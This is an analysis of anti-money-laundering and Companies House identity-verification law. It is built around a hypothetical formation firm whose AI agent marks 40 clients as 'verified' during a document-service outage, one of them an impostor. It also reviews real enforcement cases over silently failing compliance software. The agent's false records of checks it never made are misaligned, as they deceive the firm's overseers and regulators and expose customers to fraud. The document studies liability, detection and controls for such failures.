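On 10 April 2026, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that writes the money-laundering rules, proposed a more lenient approach to enforcement. Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN proposes reforms to AML CFT program requirements* (2026) explains that the proposal separates whether a firm has established a proper programme from how well the firm implements it. Once a bank has established one, the proposal would allow certain enforcement actions over implementation "only for the most serious deficiencies", according to FinCEN's *Key Changes Program NPRM* (2026). McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program* describes the threshold as a "significant or systemic" failure.

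The Federal Reserve's matching proposal, made in July, contrasts such failures with "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described both as proposals in late October. If they become final in this form, the outcome for a bank could depend on how its regulator describes the agent's failure. The regulator could describe the same failure as forty missed checks in one afternoon, which looks isolated, or as a system that records a pass whenever its reading service fails, which looks systemic even if the service has failed only once.

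On 17 November, FinCEN issued a separate proposal on company customers. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) discusses three changes, one of which concerns how often banks must collect information about a company's owners. FinCEN has already stopped requiring banks to identify and verify the owners each time a company opens another account. Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026) reports that the proposal would write this relief into the rule.

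FDIC chairman Travis Hill argued in a press release that more flexibility would let banks concentrate on the greatest threats (FDIC, 2026). That is a fair point about repetitive checks, but repetition can also catch earlier mistakes. If an agent did not check the owner's identity when a company opened its first account, the bank might not check it when the company opened a second.

### The firm's own software or a supplier's service

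The 2017 Regulations have no category for an AI agent. They define an outsourcing provider as a person, other than an employee of the firm, who does work that the firm would otherwise do. The agent is not a person, so it cannot be an outsourcing provider, but its supplier can be, depending on what the supplier does.

A formation firm that installs the agent, writes its instructions and reads its results is carrying out its own checks, and the agent is a tool, like a document scanner. If the firm instead sends client files to the supplier and gets back a list of verified names, the supplier is an outsourcing provider that happens to use an agent.

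Many products will fall between rented software and an outsourced check. For example, the supplier may run and update the agent on its own computers while the firm sets the rules and approves the results. This seems closer to outsourcing if the supplier decides what the agent does when a check fails, because the supplier then controls an important part of the work.

| | Reliance on a regulated firm | Outsourcing to a supplier | The firm's own software |
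|---|---|---|---|
| Who performs the check | A firm with its own duty to check customers | A supplier using the firm's procedures | The firm |
| Who is liable to a UK supervisor if the check is missing | The relying firm, and the other firm if it broke its own duty | The firm | The firm |
| How the firm gets the evidence | The other firm must supply it on request | Under the contract | From its own systems |
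| Advance notice under Article 18 of the EU Regulation | No | Yes | No |

In Britain, the formation firm is liable for the 40 missing checks regardless of how a court classifies the agent. The classification mainly affects the firm's contract with its supplier. A supplier's standard software terms might omit both access to the logs and the provision on liability that regulation 39 requires for outsourcing.

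Wrongly treating an outsourced agent as the firm's own software could matter more in the EU. The firm would have failed to notify its supervisor of the outsourcing, and it might also have let the supplier set clients' risk profiles, which Article 18 forbids. The firm could break these rules even if the agent performed every check correctly.

Regulation 19 requires British firms that adopt new technology, even if it is their own software, to assess the money-laundering risks it may cause and, if necessary, reduce them, both before and during its introduction. Regulation 21 requires many firms to assess the skills and integrity of employees who do compliance work. That duty does not cover software, so if an agent replaced one of these employees, Regulation 21 would not require the firm to assess the agent. Regulation 19 should fill most of this gap, since a sensible assessment would include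 testing what the agent does when a tool fails.

### Why an agent cannot stand in for a regulated firm

Regulation 39 does not allow a firm to treat its AI agent like another regulated firm and accept the word "verified" without asking how the agent reached it. The agent does not qualify because it has no duties under money-laundering law and no authority supervises it. The American conditions would also exclude it, since software cannot enter into a contract or certify its own programme each year.

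These limits have a practical purpose, because a firm has some reason to trust a check by another regulated firm. A regulated firm risks a penalty if it falsely reports a check, its supervisor can inspect its files, and it often knows the customer from its own dealings. An AI agent faces no penalty, and it may know nothing about the customer beyond what it gets from its tools and the firm using it.

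Regulation 39 limits reliance to businesses that a supervisor can hold to account. A supporter of AI agents could object that regulated firms also make false entries, and that a well-tested agent might be more accurate than a small accountancy practice. That may well be true, but the rule does not depend on which check is more likely to be right.

Excluding AI agents from the parties a firm may rely on for identity checks makes little difference in Britain, because a check the agent performs counts as the firm's own, and the firm would be liable for a skipped check either way. The exclusion matters more in the United States, where a bank that could rely on its own software might escape responsibility for the software's failures. A supplier that was itself a regulated firm could qualify under either country's rules, but the firm using the agent would then be relying on the supplier and not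 on the agent.

### When the firm breaches its duty to the 40

The formation firm had to verify each client before starting a business relationship, and under the 2017 Regulations a request to form a company counts as such a relationship. The breach therefore occurs after the agent's false entry, when the firm takes on a client it has not verified. If an alarm had sounded and staff had checked the 40 clients before going any further, the firm would have met this duty. Once the manager had approved the batch and the firm had started work for the clients, it was in breach for all 40.

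A firm may finish verifying a client while establishing the relationship, but only if this is necessary to avoid interrupting normal business and there is little risk of money laundering. The formation firm might have used this exception for some clients until the reading service recovered. But it would have had to complete their checks as soon as practicable, and the false entries hid that any checks were outstanding.

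Banks have slightly more flexibility. They can open an account before verifying the customer if they have adequate safeguards against any transactions in the meantime. But the safeguard may be a software block that lifts when the customer's status changes to "verified". In that case, an agent that falsely recorded the check would also unlock the account.

The formation firm has to verify identity "on the basis of" the document, which surely requires someone or something to examine it. The firm might argue that it verified the 40 by holding their passports, since the regulations treat a passport as an independent source, but that argument is weak if nobody and nothing examined them. It is weaker still for the impostor, because no official body had issued the false passport.

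The firm also could not decide afterwards that the 40 clients had received "simplified" due diligence. A firm can reduce the extent of its checks, or change their timing or type, for a client it has assessed as low-risk, but it must still verify the client's identity.

When the firm learns about the outage, it has reason to doubt all 40 files and must carry out due diligence again. Late checks would correct the 39 genuine clients' files but would not undo the original breaches. The firm would also have to end its relationship with anyone it could not verify and consider whether to report the impostor.

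### Whether the impostor's fraud matters

The breach would be the same if all 40 clients had been genuine, because it does not depend on the fraud. If the agent had run an adequate check and an excellent forgery had passed it, the firm would probably have complied with the rule even though it had accepted an impostor.

The fraud can affect the penalty. HMRC and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks and other financial firms, must consider any losses the breach caused to third parties. They also consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and how far the firm was responsible. The firm could argue that the missing check did not cause the customers' losses because the false passport would have passed the reading service's check anyway. Sending the same image to the service now might help show whether it would have passed.

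### Guidance and all reasonable steps

Breaching the duty to verify is also a criminal offence. Neither the offence nor a civil penalty requires a guilty mind, but the regulations give the firm two ways to defend itself.

When deciding whether the firm broke the rules, its supervisor must consider whether the firm followed relevant guidance issued by the FCA or approved by the Treasury. A criminal court must decide the same question. Following guidance is not a complete defence, and the formation firm would probably need to show that it did so in practice, including any advice on testing and supervising its systems. That would be difficult because, even if its written procedures matched the guidance exactly, the agent did not carry them out for the 40.

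The firm has a stronger protection if it "took all reasonable steps and exercised all due diligence" to comply. It then cannot be convicted of the breach, and neither HMRC nor the FCA can impose a penalty on it under the regulations. Unlike the defence in *Tesco*, this protection does not require the firm to blame another person.

The defence is demanding because it requires the formation firm to have taken all reasonable steps. The firm would want to show that it had tested the agent during simulated outages before using it, set up an alarm and regularly examined a sample of files. Larger firms may also need an independent audit function. Another obvious precaution would be ordinary software that prevents a client from being marked as verified without a matching transaction number from the reading service. This costs little compared with checking every file by hand, and a firm without it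 would struggle to argue that it had taken every reasonable step.

With those precautions in place, the firm might have a good defence if, for example, the reading service had issued false transaction numbers because of a fault nobody could reasonably have discovered. Its defence would be much weaker if the service had gone offline, since a sensible firm would test for that first.

The regulations allow HMRC and the FCA to impose a penalty on a firm, publish a statement censuring it, or do both. If the firm took all reasonable steps, the regulations expressly rule out only the penalty. On that wording, a supervisor could still publicly censure the firm for the 40 breaches, although it might see little point in doing so.

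The firm could commit a separate offence if it showed the false entries to an HMRC inspector as evidence of its checks. Regulation 88 covers false or misleading information that a person provides in purported compliance with the regulations, but only if they know it is false or are reckless about it. A manager who had read the outage report and handed over the entries without comment would probably meet that test. The firm's statement to Companies House that it had verified the 40 falls under company law, which has its own offences.

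## Identity checks on company directors

A formation firm has some choice about how to check a client under money-laundering law, but very little about how to carry out the identity check on company directors. Companies House prescribes the steps, and once the firm has completed them, it sends in a statement that changes the client's legal position. If the firm's agent skipped the steps, the damage extends beyond the firm's own files, because the client's entry on the public register may show a date for a check that nobody made.

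### Who has to verify

Since 18 November 2025, anyone becoming a director of a British company, new or existing, has had to verify their identity first. Existing directors had to verify theirs by the time their company filed its next confirmation statement, an annual filing due between 18 November 2025 and 17 November 2026 (Companies House, *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy*, 2026). The rules also cover partners who do the work of directors and "people with significant control", broadly those with more than a quarter of a company's shares or votes.

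A person who passes the check receives an 11-character personal code. They give the code to Companies House for each role they hold, which connects the check to the register.

Most people verify their identity directly, through the government's One Login service or at a Post Office. Others can use an ACSP, such as the formation firm. A Companies House official estimated in ICAEW's *ACSPs* (2025), an article from the chartered accountants' professional body, that One Login could handle 96% to 97% of the people on the register. By June 2025, while verification was still voluntary, One Login had processed at least 70,000 people and ACSPs just over 2,000.

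One Login cannot process politically exposed persons, people on sanctions lists or people without a suitable passport or driving licence. ICAEW's head of anti-money-laundering, Michelle Giddings, advised firms to ask why a client had come to them, since someone hiding their identity might prefer an ACSP. The ACSP route therefore seems to handle few people but a disproportionate share of those who most need a proper check.

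### A fixed procedure

In its guidance for ACSPs, Companies House requires the firm to complete every step of the identity check for every client. The firm collects the client's names, date of birth, home address, email address and address history for the past 12 months. It obtains identity documents, checks that they are genuine, and compares the client's face with the photograph. If the client is not in the room, the firm must also make sure it is dealing with a real person. The firm decides whether it is satisfied of the client's identity only after completing these steps.

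The firm can examine the documents using technology or have a person do it. The technology must validate any cryptographic features, such as the digital signature in a passport's chip, as well as physical features such as holograms. A person must be trained in detecting false documents and must see two documents.

An AI agent that finds a picture of a passport convincing has not performed either kind of check, because it is not a trained person and a picture does not contain the chip. The example must also assume that the formation firm's reading service validates the chip. If the service only compared images, its checks would presumably be inadequate for the other 960 clients too, at least those with chipped passports.

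A firm can use a commercial platform, but it must still decide for itself whether the client's information is true. ACCA's guidance, *Companies House identity verification*, describes the authorised corporate service provider (ACSP) as assuming "full legal accountability" for the checks. A firm that leaves every check to technology must be able to produce evidence that the technology completed every step, and the word "verified" in a file is not such evidence.

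ICAEW's *Authorised corporate service providers (ACSP) and ID verification* describes the Companies House process as "fixed for everyone", whereas the amount of checking in customer due diligence depends on the risk. In a factsheet on the reforms, the UK Government warns that money-laundering checks will not necessarily meet the company-law standard. An agent that copied the result from a client's due diligence file from last year might therefore leave the director's identity check unperformed, even though the client had been through due diligence.

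### What the firm tells Companies House

The draft regulations on identity verification became law in January 2025 as *The Registrar (Identity Verification and Authorised Corporate Service Providers) Regulations 2025*. They let an authorised corporate service provider (ACSP) deliver a verification statement once it has verified a client's identity. The statement must give the client's name and the date on which the ACSP became satisfied that the client's information was true. The ACSP must accompany the statement with a description of the evidence it relied on.

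On its online form, Companies House also asks whether a person or technology checked the documents, and it asks for each document's number, expiry date and country of issue. The firm does not send copies. An agent could take the document details from an uploaded passport without checking anything. The form does not appear to have a field for the reading service's transaction number, which only a real check would produce.

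The firm must then confirm that it is satisfied the client is who they claim to be, and that it has completed checks that meet the standard. For the 40 clients, the manager who approved the batch may well have been satisfied, so the first confirmation could be honest. The second is false, and so are the date and the record that technology checked the documents.

The firm must keep every verification request, and all the information and evidence it considered, for seven years. Failing to do so without reasonable excuse is an offence with a maximum sentence of two years. But a firm that never performed a check has little to keep, so the formation firm may have complied if it saved the 40 requests and passport images. In its guidance, Companies House also asks for evidence of the checks themselves and of failed attempts, which the formation firm could not supply.

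### The two false-statement offences

The Companies Act 2006 has a basic offence (section 1112) and an aggravated offence (section 1112A) covering a document or statement that is "misleading, false or deceptive in a material particular". The two offences differ in what the person making the document or statement must have known. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave both their present form.

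| | Basic offence (section 1112) | Aggravated offence (section 1112A) |
|---|---|---|
| State of mind | No knowledge needed, but a reasonable excuse prevents liability | The person must act knowingly |
| Maximum penalty in England and Wales | A fine | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |
| The formation firm's 40 statements | Probably 40 offences | Probably none, if nobody at the firm knew |

Companies House can also impose a penalty of up to £10,000 for most Companies Act offences without going to court, if it is satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that the person committed the offence.

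The formation firm could argue that the 39 statements about genuine clients were not materially false, since those clients were who they claimed to be. That argument looks weak. The statement is meant to report that a check took place, so whether it did is surely material.

The aggravated offence requires knowledge, and recklessness is not enough. Under the rules on attribution, the manager's honest belief probably protects the firm until somebody responsible for the filings reads the outage report. If the firm then sent Companies House another batch based on the same entries, it would be knowingly making false statements. The impostor, who knew the passport was false, could be guilty of the aggravated offence for causing the firm to deliver a false statement.

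### A reasonable excuse when software made the statement

The Companies Act does not define "reasonable excuse". Tax law uses the phrase much more often and is a useful but not binding guide. In *Perrin v HMRC* (2018), the Upper Tribunal asked whether the excuse was objectively reasonable for someone in the taxpayer's circumstances. Under the Finance Act 2009, a taxpayer who relied on another person to file a return has no excuse unless they took reasonable care to avoid the failure. An AI agent is not a person, but it would be odd if the law excused reliance on software more readily than reliance on an accountant.

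If a court took that approach, the formation firm would have to show what it did to make sure the agent's entries were true. The agent's record that the check was done would not be enough. An outage is an ordinary event, Companies House had told ACSPs to have evidence of every step, and the manager approved 40 files without any evidence. The firm would have a much better excuse if the problem had been a hidden fault in the reading service.

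Parliament included the excuse for honest filers who submit something false, and the firm could point this out in response. But the excuse most obviously protects an accountant who passes on a client's lie, while the formation firm made a false statement about its own work. A court might reasonably expect a firm to know whether it has done its own work, and so be less willing to accept an excuse.

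Even so, an excuse may be easier to establish than the defence under money-laundering law, which requires *all* reasonable steps. A firm that tested its agent properly but missed one further precaution might escape conviction under section 1112 and still face an HMRC penalty over the same client.

Companies House (2025) would usually pause enforcement for up to two months if a serious IT failure stopped a company from filing its verification statement on time. It gives this example in its policy on people who have not verified, and the company must have no other way to complete the task. The formation firm could have used its outage as a reason to file late, but it filed an untrue statement on time.

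### Losing authorisation

Companies House can act against an ACSP without a conviction. It can suspend the firm while it decides whether to remove it, and it can remove the firm if it has "reasonable cause to believe" that the firm is not fit and proper. It must normally allow at least 28 days between suspension and removal, during which the firm can object in writing. It also publishes the suspension and informs the firm's money-laundering supervisor.

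Companies House's *Fit and proper criteria for Authorised Corporate Service Providers* (2026) lists what the registrar may consider, including false or misleading statements and how a firm carries out verification. It does not require the firm to have known that a statement was false. Repeated problems count against a firm. Quick correction, co-operation and steps to prevent a recurrence count in its favour.

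A formation firm would have a fair chance of keeping its status if it found the 40 entries itself, reported them and changed the agent so that it could not record a pass without a receipt. Its chances would be worse if it waited for Companies House to ask, especially if it could say only that its supplier was investigating.

Losing ACSP status would probably hurt this kind of business more than a fine. According to ICAEW, a firm will need that status from November 2027 to file statutory information for its clients, whether or not it verifies anyone's identity. From then on, a firm that loses the status over a single afternoon of faulty identity checks could lose its filing work too.

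### The 39 genuine clients

Acting as a director while unverified is an offence under section 167M of the Companies Act, so it matters a good deal to the 39 whether they are legally "verified". They have done nothing wrong, and each has a personal code.

Section 1110A treats a person as verified once an ACSP has delivered a verification statement about them, which it defines as a statement *confirming* that the ACSP has verified the person under the regulations. The formation firm gave that confirmation, although it was false, so the 39 clients probably count as verified until Companies House withdraws that status. One could argue that a false confirmation has no effect, because the regulations let a firm deliver a statement only after it has verified the client, but then 39 innocent people would be breaking the law with no means of knowing it.

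Under the regulations, the registrar can send a "reverification notice", and the person then loses verified status unless they are verified again within 42 days, or longer if the registrar extends the period. To send one, the registrar needs reasonable cause to believe that information or evidence behind the original verification was misleading, false or deceptive. This plainly covers the impostor's passport, but it is less clear that it covers the 39, whose documents were genuine and who told the firm the truth.

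The registrar's best argument would rest on a provision about other information that the ACSP "relied upon", because the manager relied on the agent's false entry. If that argument failed, the regulations would give the registrar no way to make the 39 verify again.

The only way the regulations set out for a client to lose verification is a reverification notice. They don't remove verification automatically when the client's ACSP loses its status, although ICAEW warned in its 2025 article that clients would lose it. Companies House could ask these clients to verify directly, and most of them probably would.

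The firm cannot easily correct the record either. It can deliver a new verification statement only for someone who is not verified, and a reverification statement only for someone who has received a notice. If it checks the 39 properly the next day, it has no obvious form for reporting that. It would have to write to Companies House and admit that the original statements were false. A firm might be tempted to do the late checks quietly and leave the old dates on the register.

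### The companies and their filings

A company breaks the law if it lets an unverified person act as a director. If the 39 count as verified until the registrar says otherwise, their companies are not yet in breach. If a director ignores a notice, both the director and the company will be in breach once the period ends.

The companies almost certainly still exist. Under section 15 of the Companies Act, a certificate of incorporation is conclusive evidence that the founders met the registration requirements. Section 161 generally keeps a director's acts valid even if someone later discovers a defect in the appointment. A landlord who signed a lease with one of the 39 companies should therefore not need to worry about the reading service.

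The impostor's company is in a worse position because section 1002A lets the registrar strike off a company if there is reasonable cause to believe its registration application contained false information. Striking it off would stop new customers from dealing with it but would not return anybody's money. Until then, a customer who looked the company up might find a verified director, the name of the formation firm and the date of the check, since the register shows all three once the director has used their code.

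### Enforcement to December 2026

Companies House reported in November 2026 that more than 12 million appointments had been verified. The number of people verified may be lower, because one person can hold several appointments. As of 11 November, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements linked to their confirmation statement, and another 11.4% were on the way to compliance or enforcement (Salvador, 2026, *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*). These figures are based on recorded verifications, so they cannot show how many of the checks took place.

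Companies House first sends reminders and a default letter to people who fail to verify their identity. It can then impose financial penalties, prosecute, or refer the case to the Insolvency Service, which investigates company misconduct. It says it has used all three measures, but its November announcement gives no totals. Under its policy, a case is likely to be serious if someone has committed three or more offences in five years. Companies House wrote the policy for unverified directors, but 40 false statements made in one afternoon would also meet that threshold.

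The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) describes the agency's first convictions, on 16 September. The court fined Jill White £166 and Modinat Banjo £80 after they kept acting as directors without verifying their identities. It fined Marc Dillon, White's fellow director, £307. He had verified his own identity but knew the rules and had not taken reasonable steps to stop White from acting. All three were also convicted over late confirmation statements. The fines were small, but Dillon's case shows that prosecutors will pursue a person for somebody else's missing check.

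Action against ACSPs has grown quickly. Elemental CoSec's *Companies House Begins Suspending ACSPs & Why Law Firms Are Sitting Out*, a blog post from a company-secretarial firm, reported that 50 ACSPs were suspended and 27 had ceased in December 2025, when more than 10,000 had registered. By late August 2026, Companies House's *List of ceased or suspended ACSPs* (2026) showed roughly 220 suspended and 325 ceased.

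Companies House's *Ceased or suspended Authorised Corporate Service Providers (ACSPs)* (2025) doesn't give reasons for individual entries, so it is weak evidence of false verification. The "ceased" category includes firms that asked to leave, and a firm can be suspended over questions about its supervision or filings as well as its identity checks. More than 30 businesses, all supervised by HMRC, were suspended on 25 or 26 June, which looks more like an administrative exercise than separate discoveries of missing checks.

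No published case appears to involve an ACSP that filed a verification statement without doing the check, whether because of an AI agent or a careless clerk. Such statements may be rare, or they may be hard to find because the form looks the same whether or not the check was done. Companies House (2025) said in a December blog post that it could carry out random checks on the data ACSPs provide, but it gave no results.

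### Australia's ban on delegation

Since November 2021, Australia has required company directors to hold a director ID, a number they keep for life. Directors must apply for it themselves, online, by telephone or on paper. An accountant or formation firm cannot apply for them, and no private firm's statement can replace the government's check.

Under that rule, the formation firm could not have caused its 40 false verifications. Its agent could still have written "verified" in the firm's own files, but the government would not have issued a number to anyone it had not checked. The rule also takes the check away from a business that earns a fee when the client passes.

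The government's system could also fail to carry out a check, and a single fault there could affect far more people than a fault in one firm's agent, although officials would need to examine only one system to find it. There would also be no authorised firm to suspend or prosecute. A director could give their login to an accountant or to their own AI agent, and a system that checks only for a correct password and a plausible document may not detect this. In that case, the false application is the director's, so liability at least falls on someone who knew what they were doing. Neither country's check stops a real person from lending their name to a company that somebody else controls.

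Private firms still carry out other checks in Australia, and the bar on delegation for directors did not help the clients of one such firm. Umesh (2026), in *TPB cancels Xact Taxation registration over compliance breaches*, reports that the tax agent regulator cancelled the firm's registration in October over failures in identity checking and record-keeping.

A ban in Britain would do the most harm to people the direct route cannot handle. Companies House expected more than 7 million people to go through the checks, according to its plan for the reforms, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act* (2024). If One Login cannot process 3% to 4% of them, Companies House would have to hire staff to check about 210,000 to 280,000 people or exclude them from running companies.

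A ban therefore removes false statements by intermediaries and moves the harder checks to the state. Britain could get much of this benefit more cheaply by keeping ACSPs and requiring each technology-based statement to include a receipt number that Companies House can confirm with the reading service. The formation firm's agent would have had no such number for any of the 40.

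## How a missing check is discovered, proved and punished

No regulator appears to have punished a firm so far because an AI agent recorded a financial-crime check it never made. The closest precedents involve older software that was supposed to screen customers or monitor their transactions but stopped doing part of the job without anyone noticing. Regulators have described several of these failures in detail, sometimes including what was recorded in the minutes of internal meetings. Their findings suggest what a regulator would ask the formation firm about its 40 clients.

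### Controls that stopped working unnoticed

In June 2016 Metro Bank introduced software to look for signs of money laundering in its customers' transactions. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that the program supplying the data looked for the wrong date on new accounts. If a customer opened an account and used it on the same day, the program left the account out. Until somebody updated the account's details, the monitoring software rejected every transaction on it because it did not recognise the account number. The rejected transactions went into folders that nobody reviewed regularly.

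Starling, an app-based bank, had a wrong setting in the software that compared its customers with the UK sanctions list. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Starling, the software checked only for listed people with British citizenship or residence, who made up 39 of the 3,088 names. At least one sanctioned person opened an account.

Coinbase Europe, the Irish arm of an American cryptocurrency exchange, had outsourced much of its monitoring to a sister company in the United States. It admitted in the Central Bank of Ireland's *Settlement Notice* (2025) that 5 of the 21 monitoring rules had failed to match some transactions with addresses linked to serious crime. The sister company then ran the transactions through the corrected rules, which led to 2,708 reports of suspicious transactions, some with possible links to ransomware or child sexual abuse material.

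Australian banks must report cash transactions of A$10,000 or more to AUSTRAC, the financial-crime regulator. In November 2012, a software change at Commonwealth Bank of Australia gave a new code to some cash-machine deposits. The bank's reporting program did not look for that code, so it missed those deposits. The bank paid an A$700 million penalty, which also covered other failures, including faulty monitoring of more than 770,000 accounts.

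FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates American brokers, fined two Robinhood companies in March 2025 for many breaches. It found, among other things, that Robinhood had opened thousands of accounts without reasonably verifying the customer's identity. *Robinhood Fine*, a summary by the software vendor SteelEye, adds that Robinhood's automated identity programme approved about 14 million accounts and sometimes ignored signs of identity fraud. FINRA had already punished the company in 2021, partly because it found that software staff called "option account approval bots" had approved customers for options trading on inconsistent or illogical information, with little human supervision.

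In March 2026 FINRA settled with another broker, Stash Capital, as the law firm Willkie (2026) reports. FindKnowDo's *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for Customer Identification and Identity Theft Prevention Program* quotes the settlement at length. When Stash's systems rejected an application or produced no decision, Stash sent it through further automated reviews that did not address the reason. Stash also approved about 350 people who had given only the last four digits of their social security number, because it wrongly believed its vendor was verifying the whole number. Like AVS's age checks, the checks of their full numbers were never performed. Stash neither admitted nor denied the findings.

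| Firm | Period of the fault | What the control missed | Who found it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank | November 2012 to September 2015 | 53,506 cash reports, worth about A$625 million | The bank, after a question from AUSTRAC | A$700 million, including other breaches |
| Metro Bank | June 2016 to July 2019 | Most of 60 million unmonitored transactions, worth £51 billion | The bank, while testing another system | £16.7 million, after a 30% discount |
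| Starling | July 2017 to February 2023 | 3,049 of 3,088 sanctioned people | The bank, in an internal review | £29.0 million, after a 30% discount on most of it, including another breach |
| Robinhood | November 2018 to August 2020 | Identity checks on thousands of customers | Not announced | $26 million, including many other breaches |
| Stash Capital | January 2019 to June 2023 | Full number checks on about 350 customers, among other things | Not announced | $450,000, including other breaches |
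| Coinbase Europe | April 2021 to April 2022 | Full monitoring of 30.4 million transactions, worth €176 billion | The sister company and an outside reviewer | €21.5 million, after a 30% discount |

### The fault, the missing test and the delay

The regulators seem to have been fairly tolerant of coding errors themselves, but they were much harder on firms that had no way of noticing an error, or that noticed one and did little about it.

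Metro Bank corrected the date error on 21 July 2019, and the number of rejected transactions fell from about 1.35 million that month to 438 in August. Yet the FCA treated the breach as continuing until 17 December 2020, when Metro began comparing the number of records one system sent with the number the other received or rejected. For almost 17 months, at least 99.7% of transactions had been reaching the monitoring software, but the bank had no reliable way of knowing this.

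The FCA was applying its own rule that firms must organise their affairs with reasonable care. HMRC, not the FCA, supervises the formation firm, but the 2017 Regulations also require the firm to maintain controls over its money-laundering risks. On the FCA's reasoning, a firm could breach such a duty even on days when its agent performed every check. The same is possible under Australia's rules on social media accounts.

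FINRA has punished a firm for a missing test alone. In February 2025, it fined Banyan Securities $15,000 because the firm had commissioned no independent test of its money-laundering controls since at least 2018. FINRA's summary (2025) does not mention any customer whom the firm failed to check. An incomplete test may not be enough either. Sanctuary Securities hired a consultant to test its programme, but FINRA (2025) criticised the firm because the test missed material parts of the programme.

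The other main complaint was that Metro delayed acting after it was warned. Junior staff raised the rejected data with a senior colleague in 2017. In January 2018 a committee that included senior managers agreed to review the problem, but somebody then removed the decision from the minutes because there was "no context" and the concern had not been substantiated. An internal report that spring warned that a record might "fail silently". Another committee gave the matter to a junior employee who was about to change teams, then stopped tracking it. The first committee did not discuss it again until April 2019, when the bank found the date error.

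In March 2021 Starling's regulator, the FCA, warned the bank that it was checking customers only against sanctioned people with known links to the UK, contrary to its own policy. Nearly two years later, Starling found much the same problem in an internal review and described it as a wrong setting. The bank had apparently treated part of the problem as an acceptable risk.

Coinbase said it fixed the errors within two to three weeks of discovering them, according to The Block's *Central Bank of Ireland fines Coinbase Europe $25 million* (2025). That is a fair description of the software repair, but the sister company did not start reviewing the 184,790 transactions that the corrected rules had flagged until May 2023, and finished in March 2025. Some reports reached the authorities more than three years after the transaction, when they were presumably of little use to an investigator.

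The formation firm could probably present the outage as an ordinary fault if it found its 40 entries within a day. The entries would look much worse if an employee had asked in March what the agent does when the reading service is down, and a manager had put off answering.

### How missing checks come to light

Firms found most of these faults themselves, though partly by accident. Metro discovered the date error while testing an upgrade to its main banking system. Starling's reviewers noticed that the screening software had produced no alerts about individual customers in seven months. A working system produces many false alarms because people share names. When Starling corrected the setting and screened its 3.5 million customers again, it got about 48,000 alerts.

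Auditors and consultants can help find missing checks, although firms do not always act on their findings. In March 2019, consultants told Metro that nobody appeared to have checked whether the monitoring software was receiving complete data, and rated this a medium priority. An outside reviewer found two of the three faults behind Coinbase's failure.

Employees can also reveal a missing check, and British workers have legal protection if they report wrongdoing to the FCA or HMRC. A firm that replaces its clerks with an agent loses some of the people who might have noticed the problem. For example, a clerk who is processing passports knows when the passport-reading service is down, but a manager who only approves the agent's batch may not.

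A firm's business partners sometimes notice a suspicious pattern before the firm does. The company that processed Stash's trades warned Stash about suspicious activity in a group of accounts that shared one telephone number. About 200 accounts used the number, and Stash let people open more accounts with it for almost six months after the warning.

Supervisors also look for gaps in the data they receive, as AUSTRAC did when it asked Commonwealth Bank about missing reports. In 2023 the FCA described a tool that sends test data through firms' sanctions screening to see whether the screening catches listed names. A supervisor could test an AI agent similarly by submitting invented clients while the reading service is switched off.

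The formation firm may be most likely to be found out when the defrauded customers complain and the police or HMRC ask for the impostor's file. That would expose one missing check. The other 39 would come to light only if somebody asked why that check was missing and then looked for more.

Routine sampling would have a good chance of finding the problem sooner. If a reviewer picks 50 of the 1,000 files at random, the chance of including at least one of the 40 with a missing check is about 88%. If the agent had missed only four clients, the chance would be about 19%. Even when the sample includes an affected file, the reviewer has to compare it with evidence the agent didn't produce.

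### What the firm must keep

Under the 2017 Regulations, a British firm must keep copies of the documents and information it obtained for customer due diligence until five years after the relationship ends. It must also be able to show its supervisor that the extent of its checks was appropriate. For director identity checks, the firm must keep its records for seven years.

American rules are more specific about the check itself. A bank must record the methods it used to verify a customer, the results, and how it resolved any substantial discrepancy. It must keep that record for five years after making it, and the customer's identifying details for five years after the account closes. An AI agent could easily write a convincing description of a method it never used, so a file could look complete even under this stricter rule and still be false.

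If a firm has no record of a check, a regulator may infer that it never happened. Starling had no formal method for testing its sanctions screening and no record of any test. The FCA inferred that the bank had not tested the system when it was introduced or later. FINRA criticised Sanctuary for clearing many flagged transactions "without a reasonably documented evaluation". FINRA did not have to establish whether somebody had reviewed them without recording it.

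A criminal prosecution would be harder, because the prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the firm had not made the check. But to show that it took all reasonable steps, the firm would need evidence of them, and would again depend on its records.

Records can also help the regulator. FINRA fined Stonecrest Capital Markets $45,000, partly over 96 reports that a trade-reporting system had rejected. FINRA found that the firm received the rejection messages but did not report the trades again. Forty lines of "service unavailable" in the agent's log would be similar evidence against the formation firm. Deleting them would be far riskier than keeping them, because a court could draw an adverse inference from the gap.

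### Why the agent's own entry proves little

A clerk's signed note that they checked a passport is reasonable evidence because the clerk can testify, a lawyer can question them, and they risk their job or prosecution if they lied. None of this applies to an AI agent, and its entry is identical whether or not it checked the client, so the entry is weak evidence that the check took place.

The firm might point out that English criminal courts have long presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Under this presumption, the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches, largely on figures from Horizon, a faulty accounting system. Parliament quashed many of the convictions in 2024. In 2025 the government asked for evidence on whether to change the rule.

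Even in its current form, the presumption fits an agent's entries badly, because an agent can run exactly as its developer built it and still write a false sentence. The presumption suits a tool log better, since ordinary software adds a line to the log whenever the agent sends a request.

A receipt from the document-reading service is stronger still, and it allows the kind of comparison that Metro introduced in December 2020. Ordinary software could compare the number of clients marked as verified each day with the number of matching receipts. On the day of the outage, it would have found 40 more clients marked as verified than receipts, and could have alerted somebody before the manager approved the batch.

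But a receipt proves only what the service tested. Stash's vendor may well have returned a genuine result for each of the 350 customers, and a perfect set of receipts would not have revealed that it was checking four digits instead of nine. The firm therefore also needs evidence of what a pass means, such as the vendor's specification and the results of sending the vendor documents that should fail.

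### What reporting and repair are worth

The 30% discounts in Britain and Ireland were for settling and did not depend on the firm reporting its own breach. The FCA gives the full 30% to a firm that agrees the penalty at the first stage of its process, regardless of who discovered the breach.

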